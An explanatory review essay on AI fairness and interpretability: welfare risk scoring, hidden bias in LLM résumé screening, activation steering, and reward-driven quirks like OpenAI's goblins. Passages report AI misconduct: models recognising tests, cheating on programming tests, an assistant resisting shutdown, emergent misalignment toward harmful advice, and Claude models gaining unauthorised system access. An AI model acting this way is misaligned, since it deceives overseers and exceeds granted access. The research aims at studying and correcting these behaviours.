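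Welfare recipients could also object to particular features before the pilot, and needed only a list of features to do so. People can disagree about which features are acceptable. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee that reviewed Rotterdam's features considered age acceptable, though Amsterdam's Participation Council had called it discriminatory. The committee rejected postcodes and low literacy, and judged Rotterdam's algorithm too complex to meet the requirement that cities explain their decisions.

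An additive model allows an exact breakdown of the difference between two groups' average scores. Each feature's share of the gap is its average contribution in one group minus its average contribution in the other. If the number of addresses adds 0.3 on average for non-Dutch applicants and 0.1 for Dutch applicants, it accounts for 0.2 of the gap on the model's internal scale. Amsterdam could have used this to find the features responsible for the first model's higher scores for non-Dutch applicants. The city would still have had to decide whether those features were unfair proxies or real signs of a mistake, and the breakdown would not have shown whether a past investigator had judged someone unfairly.

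Amsterdam decided to stop based on evidence from comparing the model's flags with what investigators found, as in the health-care study. Such a test works on any model, and Rotterdam also says it suspended its black box after internal tests found bias that the city could not remove. Amsterdam's readable model may have made officials and critics better informed, but the city did not need readability to detect the bias, and readability did not provide a fair label or explain why the bias reversed.

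A random sample would have helped with both the label and the reversal. El Aazani and colleagues recommend combining risk models with random checks, so that a city does not learn only about people it already suspected. If Amsterdam had investigated a random sample of applications, it could have estimated how common mistakes were in each group without depending on caseworkers' choices of whom to investigate. Investigators would still have needed to apply the same standard to everyone.

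Such a sample could also help Amsterdam examine the caseworkers who took over again when the pilot ended. The city's analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on their biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that little evidence still exists about how deployed public-sector systems behave.

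## Language models that screen job applicants

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can ask it to explain a decision in plain words, which Amsterdam could not do with Smart Check. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision, people can read it to learn why the model rejected a candidate.

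Researchers can check a model's stated reasoning by giving the model the same résumé twice under different names. If the decision changes with the name and the reasoning never mentions race or gender, the reasoning has omitted a real influence. Economists have long used pairs of résumés like these to test human employers.

### Identical résumés under different names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They changed the names and pronouns so that each résumé appeared to come from a Black or a White candidate, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, one of which also prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

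In a simple version of the test, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model from the French company Mistral, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. When given Meta's description of its culture, Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached 12 points in some settings and always favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates.

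Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

The gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared when the models answered only yes or no. They disappeared when the models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10 per cent of candidates. An employer could therefore test a model, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence to the prompt.

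### Reasons that never mentioned race or gender

The researchers looked only at settings where a model's decisions were clearly biased. They searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender.

They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length. In one setting, it chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronoun changed its decision on 63 résumés, and neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning for any of them.

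For example, the model accepted a candidate called Tamika Williams and rejected one called Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. The reasoning for both mentioned a military or government background and a résumé format that "could be more polished". The conclusion was that Williams's core skills were transferable, but that the same background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies might keep Baker out of the top tier.

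A recruiter who saw only Baker's rejection would have had little reason to doubt the explanation. Even the two answers together are weak evidence of bias, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The evidence of bias is that, across many pairs, the changes mostly went in the same direction.

### Shifting activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias inside the models. They used short, artificial descriptions of people, such as loan or job applicants, to find the directions in a model's activations that correspond to race and gender. At each layer, the procedure for race has four steps:

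1. Run the descriptions of White and Black people through the model, and average the activations for each group over all the tokens. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that activation usually varies, so that highly variable activations do not dominate, and scale the list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
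4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both corrections at every layer and every token.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which vary equally, and the group averages are (5, 2) and (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 5.2 and 0.2 along this direction, and the midpoint is 2.7. Suppose the same résumé gives (6, 3) under one name and (2, 0) under the other. These lie at 6.6 and 1.6, so the correction moves the first back by 3.9 and the second forward by 1.1. Both end up at (2.88, 0.66), so the later layers receive the same input for both names. In a real model, names also affect activations in other directions, which this correction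 does not change.

A simpler method sets the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint. It worked for two of the models, but made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

With the midpoint correction, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The table shows the loss in general ability, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It also shows the share of candidates that each model accepted in the realistic setting.

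| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase for Gemma-3 12B. Closing an 11-point racial gap entirely by accepting more White candidates would raise the overall rate by only 5.5 points, and this model's rate rose by 13.5. The correction probably also made the model more likely to accept candidates in general.

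### What the correction shows about the cause

The paired résumés show that the names affected the decisions. The correction neutralised a particular direction in the activations and removed most of the gap, so the names had their effect at least partly through that direction. This is much stronger evidence than finding race represented in the activations, because a model can represent race without using it.

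Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard University and Morehouse College over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The correction greatly reduced this gap too, although the artificial descriptions signalled race in other ways. The models had apparently inferred race from the college, so deleting names from applications would not have been enough to prevent this bias.

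The direction may still include more than race. For example, if the descriptions of Black people also led a model to represent disadvantage or discrimination, the average difference would include those ideas, and the correction would neutralise them too.

The experiment also does not show what in the models' training led them to favour these groups. Developers may have trained them so strongly against one kind of discrimination that they learned the opposite preference, but the researchers did not test this. The correction leaves the weights unchanged, so the bias returns whenever someone runs the model without it. Employers also need access to a model's activations to apply the correction, which is why the researchers tested it only on open models. They studied only Black and White candidates and only men and women.

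### An automated search for unmentioned influences

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender, but a model may also respond to things that nobody thought to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues therefore automated the choice of what to test. They studied seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications.

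Their program first groups similar applications and picks 30 varied examples. A language model reads these and suggests factors that might affect a decision, without seeing any decisions. For each factor, a language model then writes two versions of an application, such as one with a formal tone and one without. A check then rejects factors whose two versions differ in other ways, which removed 42 per cent of the suggested factors.

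The program then compares decisions in pairs. Suppose a model reads 1,000 applications, each with and without the factor, and makes the same decision on both versions of 900. Of the other 100, it accepts only the version with the factor in 65 cases and only the version without it in 35. The factor therefore raises the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points (30 in 1,000). If it had no effect, the 100 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 300 tests.

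Testing many factors makes such chance results likely, so the researchers divide their usual 5 per cent limit by the number of factors. With 50 factors, the limit is 0.1 per cent, or once in 1,000 tests, and the 65–35 split would not meet it.

Finally, a language model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30 per cent of these pairs, the program counts the factor as mentioned and drops it. The researchers report that most factors are cited either much more or much less often than this, so the exact limit matters little.

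In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application but approved it when one sentence about the applicant's religion was changed. The model reasoned that the applicant's debts were too high for their income when it rejected the application, but that the same debts were acceptable given the applicant's good credit when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

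In hiring, the search found unmentioned preferences for women in five of the seven models and for Black-sounding names in five. It also found preferences that an audit of race and gender would have missed. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, accepted candidates with better Spanish 4 percentage points more often, although the job description did not require Spanish. Two Gemma models favoured, by 3 to 5 percentage points, loan applicants who wrote more formally or in better English.

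To test the search, the researchers told a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly dropped all 40 that the model's reasoning stated. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which preferences to plant, and the search cannot find an influence that its language model never suggests.

A more serious weakness is that the rule counts a factor as mentioned even when the explanation dismisses it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned race and gender, but in loan decisions it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could therefore pass even if race affected its decision and its explanation denied this. A faithful explanation would also have to state the factor's effect correctly.

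### Rated more hirable but offered less pay

A paired test's result also applies only to the decision tested. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire the candidate, and how much to pay. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis and used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

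Overall, the models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less pay. The largest gap was in consulting, where one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was below 3 cents. An employer who tested only the hiring decisions would have missed the difference in pay.

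The researchers also asked the models to give reasons, hoping this would make the answers fairer. Asking for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias, but it made the models 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone, depending on the prompt and on how the names signalled gender.

### Whether biased answers come with biased reasoning

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared language models' answers with their reasoning. They asked five small open models questions about social groups. Many of the questions didn't include enough information to answer them. A question might describe two people entering a restaurant and ask which of them blew it up. A larger language model judged whether the reasoning relied on a stereotype.

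Biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but for every model and type of bias, the correlation was below 0.6, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The true link may be stronger, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes.

They also gave each model some of its own earlier reasoning and asked the question again. The answers were generally fairer when that reasoning was unbiased and less fair when it was biased. So the written reasoning does affect the answer, though it may omit other influences.

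*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) examined gender bias in five open models and found that reasoning step by step helped some and harmed others. All the questions left out necessary information, so the correct answer was always that it was impossible to tell. Reasoning raised a Llama model's share of correct answers from 43 to 76 per cent on one set of questions and lowered QwQ's from 85 to 68 per cent on another.

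Pearman and colleagues also trained small networks to predict from a model's activations whether it would give a stereotypical answer. Their predictions were usually correct, with or without written reasoning, and the researchers conclude that gender bias remains inside the models. This evidence is weaker than the correction by Karvonen and Marks, because the activations must contain information about the coming answer in any case, and the researchers did not change them to see whether the answer would change.

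### When written reasoning is informative

Researchers knew before these hiring studies that a chain of thought can omit real influences on a model's answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for a new question, and their reasoning supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

Written reasoning is probably more informative when a task is hard. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may have to write down intermediate results and build on them to finish a long calculation. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish this use of reasoning as computation from rationalisation, where the text merely justifies an answer. Screening a résumé looks more like rationalisation, because the models could also decide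 with a single word.

This argument is limited even for hard tasks, because a model may need to write out a calculation of an applicant's debts and still be influenced by the applicant's religion when it judges the result. The calculation would accurately reflect part of the model's reasoning, but it would not explain why the model rejected the applicant.

A model's written reasoning can help people notice misconduct even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers. A model that plans to cheat on a long programming task may write the plan down, but a model screening applicants can slightly favor some names without planning to, so its reasoning may not reveal the preference.

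In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that the chain of thought was becoming a less reliable source of information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra usually hides its reasons. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

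Anthropic's finding is more directly relevant to the argument about hard tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The finding probably also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. As models solve harder problems internally, fewer tasks will require them to write down the steps people want to check.

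Researchers are therefore trying to read the activations themselves, for example with sparse autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a target model's activations in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without writing this down.

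The descriptions can also reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer it from the conversation, so they might show that a hiring model had inferred a candidate's race. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An employer would still need paired résumés, or a correction like the one by Karvonen and Marks, to learn whether the inferred race had affected the decision.

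## Two strange behaviours of language models traced to their training

Karvonen and Marks found where a candidate's name took effect inside hiring models, but not what in the models' training had produced the preference. OpenAI got further with two other behaviours. One was the increasingly frequent use of the word "goblin", which it traced to a reward signal used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In the other case, researchers already knew which training data had made a model malicious, and they looked inside the model to find out why such narrow data had affected its behaviour so broadly.

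### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the first case. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked how often ChatGPT used certain verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A goblin in a metaphor is harmless, and the increases did not seem especially alarming.

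Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", gave the model a standing instruction to be playful and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it, whereas a fashion from the internet would have spread more evenly.

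The instruction explained part of this, but the word was also becoming more common from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. With help from its coding agent, Codex, it compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

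This comparison resembles the paired résumés but is less controlled, because two answers to the same task differ in more than one word. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again would test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so. The uncertainty matters little for the correction, since removing the reward removes the incentive whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness.

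### How the word spread

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the word during training and found that mentions without the instruction grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per million answers with the instruction, they might go from 1 to 2 per million without it. Both kinds of answer come from the same weights, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a change to one will leave the other unaffected.

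Later training could then spread the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If some rewarded answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

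OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option, and OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress them. The instruction only hides the habit, whereas the training changes address its source. A later model trained without the reward would be the best test of the diagnosis, but OpenAI's account, published on 29 April, does not include one.

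OpenAI found the cause by counting words and comparing rewards, without needing to examine the network's activations. This worked because mentions of goblins are easy to count and because OpenAI had the training answers and their scores, which outsiders don't have. A slight preference for some applicants' names would be much harder to find this way, since no particular word would reveal it.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

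In the second case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

The researchers first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. In each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model harmful in general, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

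The researchers measured the effect with 44 questions. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong training answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because the judge put absurd answers in a separate category, and models trained on obvious mistakes gave more of those.

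Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that the training drew on something the model had already learned. Some of the resulting models mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy", in their chains of thought.

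The training data almost certainly caused the behaviour, because the researchers chose the data and compared the results with models trained on correct answers. But the data alone do not explain why training a model on advice about cars would affect its views on robbery.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for the link, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that many researchers adopted to deal with superposition. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which almost every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Researchers call the entries of z latents, or features, although they are not inputs like an applicant's income. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the type that OpenAI used:

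z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. Earlier types kept z sparse by adding a penalty for large entries, which also shrank the entries that remained.

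Suppose there are only two activations, b is zero, and the autoencoder has three latents, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If the activations are (4, 2), their dot products with these directions are 4, 2 and 4.4. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the largest, 4.4, and rebuilds the activations as 4.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.52, 2.64). The loss is 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.64, and training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors over many tokens.

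Researchers hope that allowing only a few latents to be active at once will make each one represent a single recognisable concept, but the loss does not require this. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 were active for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the middle layer of the base model, the version not yet trained as a chatbot.

### Finding the toxic persona

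The researchers then searched for latents that could explain the change in behaviour:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and calculated how much the average activation of each latent had increased.
2. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o by adding each latent's direction to its activations at every token. They kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, discarding any strength that made more than a tenth of the answers incoherent. This left ten latents.
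4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The most powerful latent, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was number 10 in the ranking. In ordinary documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. It separated such prompts from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.96.

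When the researchers raised the latent in the original GPT-4o, the model responded like a comically evil character. Its response to an offer of one wish was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Lowering the latent in the misaligned models made them less harmful, so it helps to cause their harmful behaviour.

A further experiment suggests why the fine-tuning raised this latent. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the latent, changed nothing else, and measured the model's loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the datasets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Acting like a toxic character therefore makes the model more likely to produce the bad car advice it is trained on, but such a character also gives other harmful advice, such as recommending bank robbery.

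This is probably only part of the mechanism. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastically bad advice, and they could also make the model misbehave. Different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single latent.

Later studies support the idea that the persona comes from earlier training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers extracted the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning and compared its effects with those of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar latents in four open models. Raising individual latents caused as many as 62 per cent of a harmless model's answers to be misaligned, and lowering them brought harmful models back almost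 to normal. The team also searched a million web documents from an open training collection for the latents' origins, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source, but retraining without them would be a much stronger test.

### A quick correction

Wang and colleagues found that a little more fine-tuning largely reversed the misalignment. They took a model that had become malicious after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, using fewer than 200 examples, the judge marked 0.1 per cent of its answers as misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned.

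After training on the health advice, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent stayed somewhat above the original level. On a broader set of tests, some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

A developer who guessed that good examples would help could apply this correction without knowing about the latent. The latent may be more useful as a warning. It became more active when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the 44 questions revealed no misalignment until a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model passed all 44 questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

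The researchers acknowledge that their case was easy, because they knew what behaviour to look for, could reproduce it reliably, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent still came 58th out of 2.1 million. But without a known behaviour to measure, they could not have tested which of the top latents mattered.

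The wrong answers were also artificial. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as faulty code and bad solutions to mathematics problems, the toxic persona latent was hardly active. Some of these models gave harmful answers, as did models trained on good human answers, but mainly when they had also become incoherent. A developer who finds a harmful model therefore cannot assume that this latent is responsible.

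### Tracing an output to training examples

Vetter and colleagues traced a latent to documents. Training-data attribution is the more general task of finding which training examples are responsible for an output. The obvious method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but training runs also differ by chance, so researchers have to repeat the experiment many times. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 random starting points, the team trained one model on all the data and 50 models each missing one of the 50 examples, which took 2,550 training runs.

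Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output to be explained. L is the model's loss, and ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, measures how those rates change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would shift if z had less influence on training, and multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) estimates how that shift would affect the output.

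Suppose a model has a single weight w, always predicts w, and trains on 100 numbers with an average of 5. If the loss for a number y is ½(w − y)², training ends at w = 5. One of the numbers is 9, and we want to know how it affects the loss on a new case, 6. The two gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 6 = −1, and H is 1, so the influence is 4. Dividing by the 100 examples gives a predicted rise of 0.04 in the loss on the new case if the 9 is removed. Retraining without the 9 gives w = 4.96 and raises the loss by 0.041.

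H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a language model with a billion weights it would contain 10¹⁸ numbers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating each layer's part of H with much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with a few million. They still had to compute a separate gradient for each training text they considered, and could search only a fraction of the training data.

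In one of the outputs studied, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing". In the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a passage of science fiction in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. These are plausible sources for the answer, but influence was generally spread over many texts, so deleting one or two would probably have changed little.

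### Doubts about influence functions

The one-weight example works because training reached the exact minimum of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that developers usually stop training a neural network before that point, and that the loss may curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula is not valid. The standard fixes make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Grosse and colleagues had also warned that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks, and they expected the method to miss large reorganisations of a model during training. Their calculations covered only the first stage of training, whereas the goblins and the bad car advice came in later stages.

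Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models. They identified all the training sentences with a certain property, such as reflexive words like "himself", or a certain fact, such as Poland's capital. They trained one model with these sentences and one without, to confirm that the sentences had taught the model the rule or fact, and then checked whether influence functions gave them high scores. On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the rule or fact, and the results varied with the method and the task.

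*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites recent studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed a language model's training data. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect an example, and perhaps to retrain without a group of similar ones, but it does not prove that the example caused the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ordinary keyword search was better than influence functions at finding the texts that stated a fact. OpenAI, too, used a word search to find the goblins in its fine-tuning data.

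### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors, and networks often compensate when a researcher switches a part off, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Most methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. The team now works on practical problems and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought.

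One of its examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They understood little about how the model recognised a test, and a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

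The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to reduce their errors, and concluded that this work had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The persona study fits this account well. Wang and colleagues did not know in advance that they were looking for a toxic character, and they found that sparse autoencoders generated ideas to test more quickly than simpler methods did.

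Nanda also sees a practical need to explain misconduct. If a model put a serious security flaw into important code, it might just have been confused, and people would be unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. The DeepMind team regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not call for an end to it.

Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that its interpretability team had mainly pursued a full understanding of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, and a growing need to find the root causes of real models' misbehaviour, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. The team's newer tools may help find these causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues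 gave AI agents text descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations. These agents investigated the model more successfully than agents without the descriptions, sometimes even without access to its training data.

### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Five days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. In all these tests, the models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

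Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August while the investigation was still under way, attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. In the first three, the models could reach the internet only because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly. Anthropic also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, two tendencies it had already described in reports on its models. In the autumn it published an assessment of the incidents and, according to its *Alignment* page, a 9 October report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances drove its decision.

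The causes Anthropic named in August require different kinds of work. Developers can correct a faulty test environment the same day. "Motivated reasoning" describes how the models behaved but does not identify the examples or rewards that taught them to do so, so developers have nothing as specific to remove as the reward for goblins.

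## A language model built to be interpretable

Wang and colleagues had to search 2.1 million latents for the toxic persona and then work out what it represented. Developers could instead choose the concepts before training and make the model use them. This would extend transparency by design to large neural networks, as Swamy and colleagues recommend. In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights trained this way. Julius Adebayo, who had led the tests of saliency maps on networks with planted shortcuts, supervised the project. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

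### Two older designs

Steerling-8B adapts the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The first part of such a network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and the second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. For example, a model that grades arthritis might first score a knee X-ray for bone spurs and joint narrowing. A doctor who disagrees about the spurs can correct that score and see how the grade changes. The developers must label the training images with the concepts as well as the grade.

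A concept's score can carry hidden information about something else, a problem known as concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling-8B, gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Or suppose patients with bone spurs score 0.90 at one hospital and 0.89 at another. A doctor would read both scores as "spurs present", but if the second part of the model is flexible, it could use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. Training encourages this if knowing the hospital helps predict the label, as it did for the COVID-19 models.

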